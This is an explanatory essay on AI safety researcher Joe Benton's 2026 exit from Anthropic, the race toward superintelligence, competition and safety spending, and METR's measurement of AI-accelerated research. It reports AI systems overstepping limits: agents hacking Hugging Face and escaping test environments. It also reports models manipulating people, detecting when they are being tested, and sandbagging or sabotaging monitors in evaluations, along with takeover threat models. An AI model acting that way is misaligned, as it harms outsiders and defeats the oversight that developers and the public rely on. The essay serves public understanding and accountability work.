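# Joe Benton's warning about the race to superintelligence

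## Who Joe Benton is and what he said

Joe Benton is an AI safety researcher who managed the Scalable Oversight team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, until late August 2026. On 11 September 2026 he publicly explained why he had left. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that AI companies are racing to build systems much smarter than any human, that humanity may not survive the result, and that the public cannot see what happens inside the companies. He demanded fuller disclosure of progress, stricter reporting of safety incidents, safety frameworks that meet minimum standards, and independent checks that companies follow them. Three days earlier another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a similar warning, and much of the press treated the two departures as one story.

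A *frontier AI company* is one that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Benton uses *superintelligence* to mean an AI system much smarter than any human. He does not say at which tasks or by how much, so the term does not set a measurable threshold. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Benton does not use that word in his essay, but he means the same thing when he writes about AI systems whose drives and desires diverge from those of any human overseer.

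*Scalable oversight*, the focus of Benton's former team, is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. If an AI system writes ten thousand lines of code overnight, for example, no engineer will read all of it carefully. Researchers therefore look for ways to help people check such work, such as having a second model point out suspicious passages or having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. But these helpers are also AI systems, and they may share the faults of the system they check.

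### From Oxford to Anthropic to METR

Benton did his doctorate in statistics at Oxford, under Arnaud Doucet and George Deligiannidis, on the theory of diffusion models, according to *About Me*, a personal page from his time as a member of technical staff at Anthropic. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. His best-known paper from his doctorate, *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (2023), proved that the number of steps such a model needs grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions in the data, under very weak assumptions about the data.

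Benton worked on AI safety alongside mathematics. At Redwood Research, he worked on detecting when a model reaches its answer by an abnormal internal route, and at the Alignment Research Center, he tried to formalize informal reasoning about neural networks. He also worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. He counted himself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many AI safety researchers come from this movement.

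At Anthropic he joined the Alignment Science team and began with adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. He was first author of *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), which tested whether Anthropic's then-current models could steer people into bad decisions, slip bugs into code, hide their abilities from testers or undermine a monitoring system, and concluded that modest precautions were enough for those models. *Joe Benton*, a profile by MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, describes him as working on scalable oversight, with a side interest in reading models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. He went on to manage the Scalable Oversight team and to lead the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers to do safety projects under the guidance of Anthropic staff. His expertise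 is therefore in supervising and testing models, whereas Coxon's was in training them.

Benton's new employer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and examines companies' claims about their safety. It grew out of the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, where Benton had also worked. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company presents its argument and evidence about how dangerous its current models are. In the same weeks, METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving AI agents inside the company, and had found several new weaknesses. Benton was therefore leaving Anthropic for an organisation that inspects Anthropic, and whose working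 terms affect how independent it can be.

### The order of events

Benton wrote on 11 September that he had left "two weeks ago", which puts his departure at about 28 August. In early September he announced on X that he was moving to METR and wrote that "Anthropic has been great to me". Coxon's resignation post followed on Tuesday 8 September. On Friday 11 September Benton published his essay, together with a shorter thread on X. The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported.

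Benton had already left, and had said where he was going, before Coxon posted anything. In the essay, Benton says he had meant to write about the decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Coxon influenced when Benton explained his departure but had no part in the departure itself.

Several headlines obscured the two-week gap between Benton's exit and his warning. *Joe Benton Quits Anthropic Safety Team* (Mehta, 2026), in the Indian daily Free Press Journal, combined the two events in its headline, although the article gives the gap correctly. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) presented him as part of a wave of departures, alongside Josh Engels, a safety researcher who was also leaving for METR, in his case from Google DeepMind. The article explained that both were going there to investigate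 incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions. Someone who read only the headlines would think Benton quit in alarm the week of Coxon's post. They would be wrong about the sequence but right about the motive, since the title of Benton's own piece gives holding AI companies accountable as his reason for leaving.

The label "second insider" dates from the same week, when the New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) counted Coxon as the first and Benton as the second. That count is correct only if it is limited to people who had left Anthropic and spoke out that September. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, head of the company's Safeguards Research team, announced that he was leaving and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) called the letter cryptic, and Sharma did not say why he was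 leaving. Two researchers still at Anthropic had also publicly backed Coxon before Benton published anything.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. He worked on it at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On the day he resigned, he wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said both were racing towards superintelligence that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He expected that superhuman systems would soon be able to hack anything, overturn whole fields of knowledge overnight and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press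 express fear in private.

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks OpenAI's staff have not grasped what is at stake for civilisation, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) in Fortune. He thinks Anthropic's staff have, but that they are locked in a race to reach superintelligence first because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly. He closed by asking researchers at the AI companies whether they would keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to call for different conditions.

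Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that the post had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on Wednesday 9 September that it had over 115 million views. Views are the safer measure, because X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for many views.

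The timing of Coxon's post helped. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that on the day of the post, OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

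Coxon was more guarded in his interview with Axios than in the post, saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that companies under pressure to race would later have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that people inside use excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pressing on, and that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. These remarks make his charge much narrower than his statement that neither company was acting responsibly might suggest. He accused Anthropic of taking part in the race at all, but named no rule it had broken. He left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, which he offered as proof that he was not talking up the company's value.

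Colleagues supported Benton's account of what insiders believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was once Benton's manager, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). (Axios says Marks leads scalable oversight, Benton's old field; Nolan says he leads a team called Cognitive Oversight.) Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reports that, in internal messages seen by The New York Times, employees remarked that Coxon had merely said in public what they had long been saying among themselves. It adds that staff at OpenAI, Meta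 and Google had been using encrypted chats and private dinners to organise efforts to raise awareness of the risks.

Politicians also responded. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on its development.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment (Fortune, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson later told the press that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about both the benefits and the risks of AI. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* gives the fullest version of the statement. The company pointed to its testing of models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy. This is its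 *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do when it finds them. The spokesperson added that the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models".

Little of this contradicts Coxon. He had attacked the race, and the company defended its precautions while conceding that companies ought to be able to slow down together. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* observed that Anthropic's wish for a legal way to coordinate broadly overlaps with the remedy Coxon proposed. But the spokesperson spoke of pacing the *release* of models, while Benton worries about progress inside the companies. A company can hold back a release and still train the model and use it internally.

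Those statements were responses to Coxon. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever responded to Benton by name. There is no good reason to read Amodei's call for a slowdown as a reply to Benton. It came a day after Benton's essay, but The Straits Times reported it in the context of Coxon's departure and the wider worry about superintelligence.

### Benton's argument, step by step

The essay is about a page and a half long. Its argument can be laid out as ten premises and four demands. Benton asserts the first five premises as fact.

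1. Frontier AI companies are racing to build AI systems that can improve themselves, and the aim is superintelligence.
2. Competition pushes every one of these companies to underinvest in safety, because falling behind costs too much. Many safety researchers feel trapped: if their company stops, less conscientious people take its place, and if it carries on, they may take part in enormous harm.
3. Worrying incidents have begun. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Anthropic has been spared anything as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.
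4. Fear of these systems is common among the people who build them, and reaches the top. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
5. The public cannot see the frontier. A company could go through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster with each round, or could lose control of its systems, and nobody outside would know.

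Three predictions follow.

6. If the companies succeed, AI progress may go from fast to uncontrollable.
7. Within the next couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any human alive, with drives that differ from their overseers' and capabilities that people cannot effectively constrain.
8. Humanity may not survive this. If the pace continues and the industry gives safety no greater priority, Benton expects much worse incidents, and AI systems could permanently disempower humanity within a few years.

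Then come two judgements about what stands in the way of a remedy.

9. Engineers can probably build the technical means to manage the pace of progress. What is missing is political will, and also legal cover, because companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would risk prosecution under competition law. Merely holding progress at today's pace could be a win.
10. The political will is unlikely to come while the frontier stays invisible to outsiders.

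From these Benton draws his recommendations. He addresses them to the public, as things to demand of the companies.

- **Disclosure.** Companies should reveal more about how fast capabilities are growing and how close they are to AI that improves itself.
- **Incident reporting.** There should be stricter requirements to report safety incidents and *near misses*, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
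- **Minimum standards.** Companies should produce safety frameworks that reach a minimum level of adequacy.
- **Independent checks.** Companies should submit to outside assessment of whether they meet those standards.

Benton supports some of his factual premises better than others. For the first, he links to pages on which Anthropic and OpenAI discuss AI that speeds up AI research, which support him at least on where the companies are heading. The incidents in premise 3 rest on published investigations, but that luck spared Anthropic is his own reading, and he gives no grounds for it in the essay. Premise 2 is a claim about cause and effect. He states it flatly, as something an insider knows, and gives no figure for what any company spends. On X he was blunter, writing that AI companies "are underinvesting in safety". In premise 5 he claims only that something *could* happen unseen, which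 is easier to defend than a claim that it has. His only evidence for it is in the thread, where, as Mehta summarises him, he said the world learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents broke out onto the public internet.

Benton hedges most of his predictions. He says that progress *may* become uncontrollable, that humanity *may* not survive, and that AI systems *could* disempower it. He gives no probability of his own and cites Hubinger's instead. He says outright only that he expects worse to come if the present pace and priorities continue. A reader can reject the two-year timetable in premise 7 and still accept the rest.

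Benton's demands depend less on his predictions than the tone of the essay suggests. They follow most directly from premises 5 and 10, which together say that people will not support restraint against a danger they cannot see, so the first step is to make it visible. Someone who thinks extinction far-fetched might still want companies to report it when their software breaks into another firm's computers. It is harder for Benton to answer someone who thinks the danger is close. If it is as near as premise 7 allows, disclosure and audits look slow, because they have to produce public concern, and the concern has to produce law, before anything restrains a company. In premise 10 Benton treats visibility as a precondition for stronger measures, but he does not discuss whether there is time for that sequence.

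Benton asks for less than many who cited him that week may have assumed. He does not call for a ban on superintelligence or a halt to development, which Sanders wanted, and he does not ask former colleagues to resign. He also does not say who would set the minimum standards, what would make a framework adequate, how close a near miss must be before a company has to report it, or what should happen to a company that fails an assessment. He admits that METR cannot do the work alone.

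## Does competition make AI companies spend too little on safety?

Whether competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, as Benton claims, depends on what *underinvest* means. A company underinvests by the industry's own standard if it spends less on safety than it would choose to if it and its rivals could all bind themselves to the same rule. It underinvests by society's standard if it spends less than the public would want, given that most of the people an AI disaster would harm own no shares in the company. Spending here includes money, staff, computing power and time. Time counts because a company that waits for its safeguards to catch up gives its rivals a chance to gain on it.

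### A race between two companies

A small game with invented numbers makes the premise precise. Two companies compete to lead in AI, and leading is worth 10. Each decides whether to be careful or fast. If both choose the same, each has an even chance of leading. If only one is fast, it leads 90% of the time. Speed also raises the chance of a disaster, from 2% if both are careful to 6% if one is fast and 10% if both are. Each company loses 50 in a disaster, whoever caused it.

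A company's expected result is its chance of leading times 10, minus the chance of disaster times 50:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Company is fast | 9 − 3 = 6 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

Each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if the rival goes slow, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival goes fast. So both go fast and end with 0, when they could have had 4 each by going slow. Each still leads half the time, so neither gains an advantage, and the risk is eight percentage points higher. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless and both know the odds.

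The result changes with how much a company would lose in a disaster. Whatever its rival does, going fast raises the company's chance of leading by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4, and raises the chance of disaster by 4 points. If the company would lose 50 in a disaster, the added risk is an expected loss of 2, so going fast is better for it. If it would lose 100, the expected loss is 4 and the company is indifferent. Above 100, being careful is always better. The trap therefore depends on how much of the disaster's damage a company counts as its own loss. If a disaster did 1,000 of damage to the world, a company that expected to bear 50 of it would race, but one that expected the courts to make it bear 150 would not.

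An outside rule with a small penalty could also remove the incentive to go fast. When the disaster cost is 50, a company gains only 2 by going fast instead of being careful, so any fine larger than 2 would be enough. Karpf (2026) uses the same logic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that technology follows the money and that regulation determines where the money goes. But liability is limited, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and no one would be left to collect damages after human extinction.

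This game optimistically assumes that caution costs the companies nothing as long as both are cautious. If it cost each of them 5 in delayed sales, two companies that could sign a binding agreement would agree to go fast, because each would get 0 that way and −1 if both were cautious. But the world, with 1,000 at stake, would still gain 80 from the lower risk if both were cautious. An agreement among companies can therefore raise safety to the level that is best for the industry and still leave it far below the level that is best for society.

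### Why a frightened company might race anyway

Many people at these companies think a disaster could kill them too. For them, the loss from a disaster is surely far above 100. In the game, that means they should be careful, yet their companies are racing.

Distrust, unlike greed, can explain this. In a changed version of the example, one fast company is as dangerous as two, so there is a 10% chance of disaster whenever anyone is fast, and each company loses 200 in a disaster. If its rival is careful, a company gets 1 on average by being careful and −11 by being fast. If its rival is fast, it gets −19 by being careful and −15 by being fast. Each company therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Both being careful is stable, and so is both being fast, but both being fast is far worse for everyone.

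Game theorists call this an assurance game. Proof that the rival is being careful is enough to solve it, but would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice even against a careful rival. Much of the argument about AI companies is over which of these two games they are playing.

### The Oxford model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a more general version. Any number of teams, *n*, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. Seeing another team win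 safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But it also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero with two teams, but only to 60% with five.

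Enmity plays the same role as the disaster cost in the smaller game, since both measure how bad losing is compared with catastrophe. The Oxford model also includes the number of competitors, and adding more increases the risk in most cases. Surprisingly, more information can increase it too. When two teams (again with *μ* and *e* at 1) learn their own and each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. The leader then knows exactly how much safety precaution it can take without losing its lead. That amount depends on its distance from the runner-up, so it is very small in a close race.

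In the model, danger rises if rivals learn how close they are and nothing else changes. That is awkward for Benton, whose first demand is that companies disclose how fast they are progressing. But the model includes no regulator or agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Benton wants disclosure to create the political will for limits, a step the model leaves out.

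Both models also treat safety purely as a cost. Dario Amodei (2026) disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete for staff, customers and good press by being responsible. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this effect, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. However, Amodei accepts Benton's premise, calling the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and concedes that a company that leads in order to raise others' standards also speeds up the field.

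### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The clearest evidence for the premise is a change to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that doesn't include this pledge.

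Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

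This is the reasoning of the assurance game, and an appendix to the policy follows it closely. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race among companies that do not trust each other's precautions, which is the race actually taking place.

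This episode is limited evidence that competition reduces safety spending, for two reasons. First, Anthropic said in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of pressure. Second, it had other motives. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. One of these was a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, which the think tank RAND had judged "currently not possible". A company does not cut its safety budget by dropping a promise it could never have kept. Anthropic added that it had put its existing tier of safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. Competition helped to weaken a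 commitment, but the episode does not establish whether it reduced the safety work being done.

### The belief in having to lead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and resigned around the end of August 2026, at about the same time as Benton. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in late November, Zarkesh (2026) writes that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise that keeps it ahead easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

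According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to research capabilities at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh counts both the dropped pledge and Anthropic's retreat from a plan to end "zero data retention" as cases of a safety policy giving way to competition. Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not store business customers' exchanges with its models.

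Zarkesh goes further than Benton, arguing that a company that justifies its speed by distrusting its rivals has a reason to keep distrusting them, because thinking better of them would weaken its excuse for racing. In the assurance game, each side's choice depends on what it believes about the other. If Zarkesh is right, one side's beliefs lean towards suspicion for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and the companies could stay stuck in the bad outcome even after their rivals had become more careful. Coxon had said much the same about Anthropic's staff in September.

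This is one former employee's testimony about motives, and the letter gives no example of Anthropic skipping a safety measure that was ready to use. Coxon likewise said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, though he had been there only briefly. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices, which are the main counterevidence.

### Companies that slowed down

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down on its own, which suggests that going fast is not always in a company's interest. It first slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts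 tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models for two weeks. When that pause ended, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The pause is good evidence against a strong reading of Benton's premise because OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic at the time. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and reported that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept that commitment while it was behind, six months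 after Anthropic had given up a similar pledge as unworkable in a race.

Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI in pausing. It said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that by late September both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

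Anthropic's largest step came at the end of November, when Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company used the time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

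All of this fits Benton's wording, that competition *pushes* companies, better than the idea that it leaves them no choice. OpenAI paused after frightening events or after reaching a threshold it had set for itself, so it may still have been moving too fast beforehand. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, but the company was in a better position to delay than most. Karpf had pointed out in September that it was winning the race, and it announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Outsiders also have to take the companies' reasons on trust. Liu quotes online commenters who wondered whether a "safety pause" might become the standard way to explain a training run that had gone badly.

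The companies' own appeals for restraint are stronger evidence for Benton. By September their leaders were asking governments and rivals to impose a slowdown. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) attributed these appeals to a race that none of them thought it could safely slow alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. A company that says it would slow down if everyone else did is admitting that it moves faster than it would under a common rule. By the industry's own standard, that is underinvestment in safety, at least of time. The admission is somewhat weaker as evidence because a leader gains if everyone stops where they are, and a laggard gains if the leader waits. But leaders and laggards have both made this appeal, which is an unusual one for a company about to sell shares.

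### What the companies spend

Spending and staffing are harder to judge because the frontier companies do not appear to publish what share of their budget, workforce or computing power goes to safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but he gives no number.

Two partial figures are available. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety-related projects. We can't tell how large a shift this is without knowing the sizes of the teams they left and joined, but it suggests that Anthropic's leaders thought the earlier balance was wrong. According to Liu, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of AI agents in training uses computing power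 equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. A rival could save that computing power by skipping the monitoring, which is how Benton's premise would work in practice. However, the estimate covers only one safeguard in one part of OpenAI.

Even with a company's full accounts, people could disagree about what counts as safety spending. A filter that stops a model from helping to build a weapon clearly counts. But training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company would pay for much of it even if it weren't worried about catastrophe. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks companies could slow down further on their own. She also warns that companies describe their safety work too vaguely for outsiders to confirm or refute what they say, including any claim that they are doing enough.

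## Recursive self-improvement and how fast AI is now speeding up AI research

How much a six-week delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Benton warns that if the companies succeed in building AI that improves itself, progress "may go from merely fast to uncontrollable". He is describing *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but much less evidence on whether that speed-up would lead to further speed-ups.

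### Help, speed-up, automation and explosion

People who say that AI is improving itself often mean only that it helps human researchers. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to its codebase as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so that isn't eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

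Researchers' own estimates of their gains from AI are also hard to use. In July, METR (2026) listed two estimates, a fourfold gain at Anthropic and a twofold gain in a METR study, and noted that both came with strong warnings. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

A new technique can also raise the pace of progress once, without causing further acceleration. This seems to have happened in 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures. On that test, a model gets five attempts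 to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training their models for such conditions. A real speed-up can therefore be limited to the kinds of task that companies train for.

Full automation means AI does the research without people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the threshold at a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers in the world, if it could only have one or the other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares such a system to a 3D printer that can print itself a finer print head. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years.

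Full automation does not guarantee an *intelligence explosion*, in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. A company could replace all its researchers with AI, jump to five times the old pace and stay there, because each new idea is harder to find than the one before.

### When does progress feed itself?

Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research *f* times faster, while the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. Each doubling then takes *d*/*f* times as long as the one before it. If the first takes 12 months and *f* is 2, everything depends on whether *d* is above or below 2:

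| Length in months | *d* = 1.6 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.6 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 7.7 | 12 | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 12 | 23.4 |
| Fifth | 4.9 | 12 | 29.3 |
| All five | 40.3 | 60 | 98.5 |

If *d* is 1.6, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, so even an infinite series of doublings would take only 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. If *d* is 2.5, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, and progress slows down even though every generation of AI doubles the speed of research. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without causing an explosion.

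Endless doublings within five years are impossible, so something the model leaves out must eventually limit them. The most important omission is computing power, because researchers need scarce chips to test their ideas. A common simple assumption is that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so if the number of chips stays the same, research speeds up only with the square root of the labour. In the example, a doubling of capability that doubles the effective labour but adds no chips makes research only about 1.41 times faster, not 2. With *d* still at 1.6, each doubling now takes 1.13 times as long as the last, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

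Companies keep adding chips, but chip deliveries don't speed up when research does. If doublings get shorter, fewer new chips arrive during each one, so the shortage would limit research more as it sped up.

Experiments also take time, however clever the researcher. Suppose that no doubling of capability can take less than two months, because someone has to train a model and test it. With *d* at 1.6, and ignoring the chip shortage, the doublings get shorter until the ninth, which takes about two months, and then stay that length. Strictly speaking, the explosion is then over, but capability would still be growing 64-fold a year, which could easily be more than a company or a government could control. A large enough speed-up could therefore make AI progress "uncontrollable", as Benton puts it, even if the acceleration eventually stopped.

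Nobody knows the values of *f* and *d*, and they may change. Capability also has no natural unit, so it isn't obvious what counts as a doubling. However, outsiders can try to measure whether progress has become faster and whether AI is the reason.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

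METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

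Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A doubling is therefore METR's best estimate for Anthropic alone, and the evidence for the industry as a whole is weaker.

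Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That explanation doesn't fit the data once the unreleased models are included.

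METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI on its own would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute growth did not speed up. But it is much less sure about the 80%, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution, so the estimate that matters most to Benton's argument is the hardest for outsiders to check.

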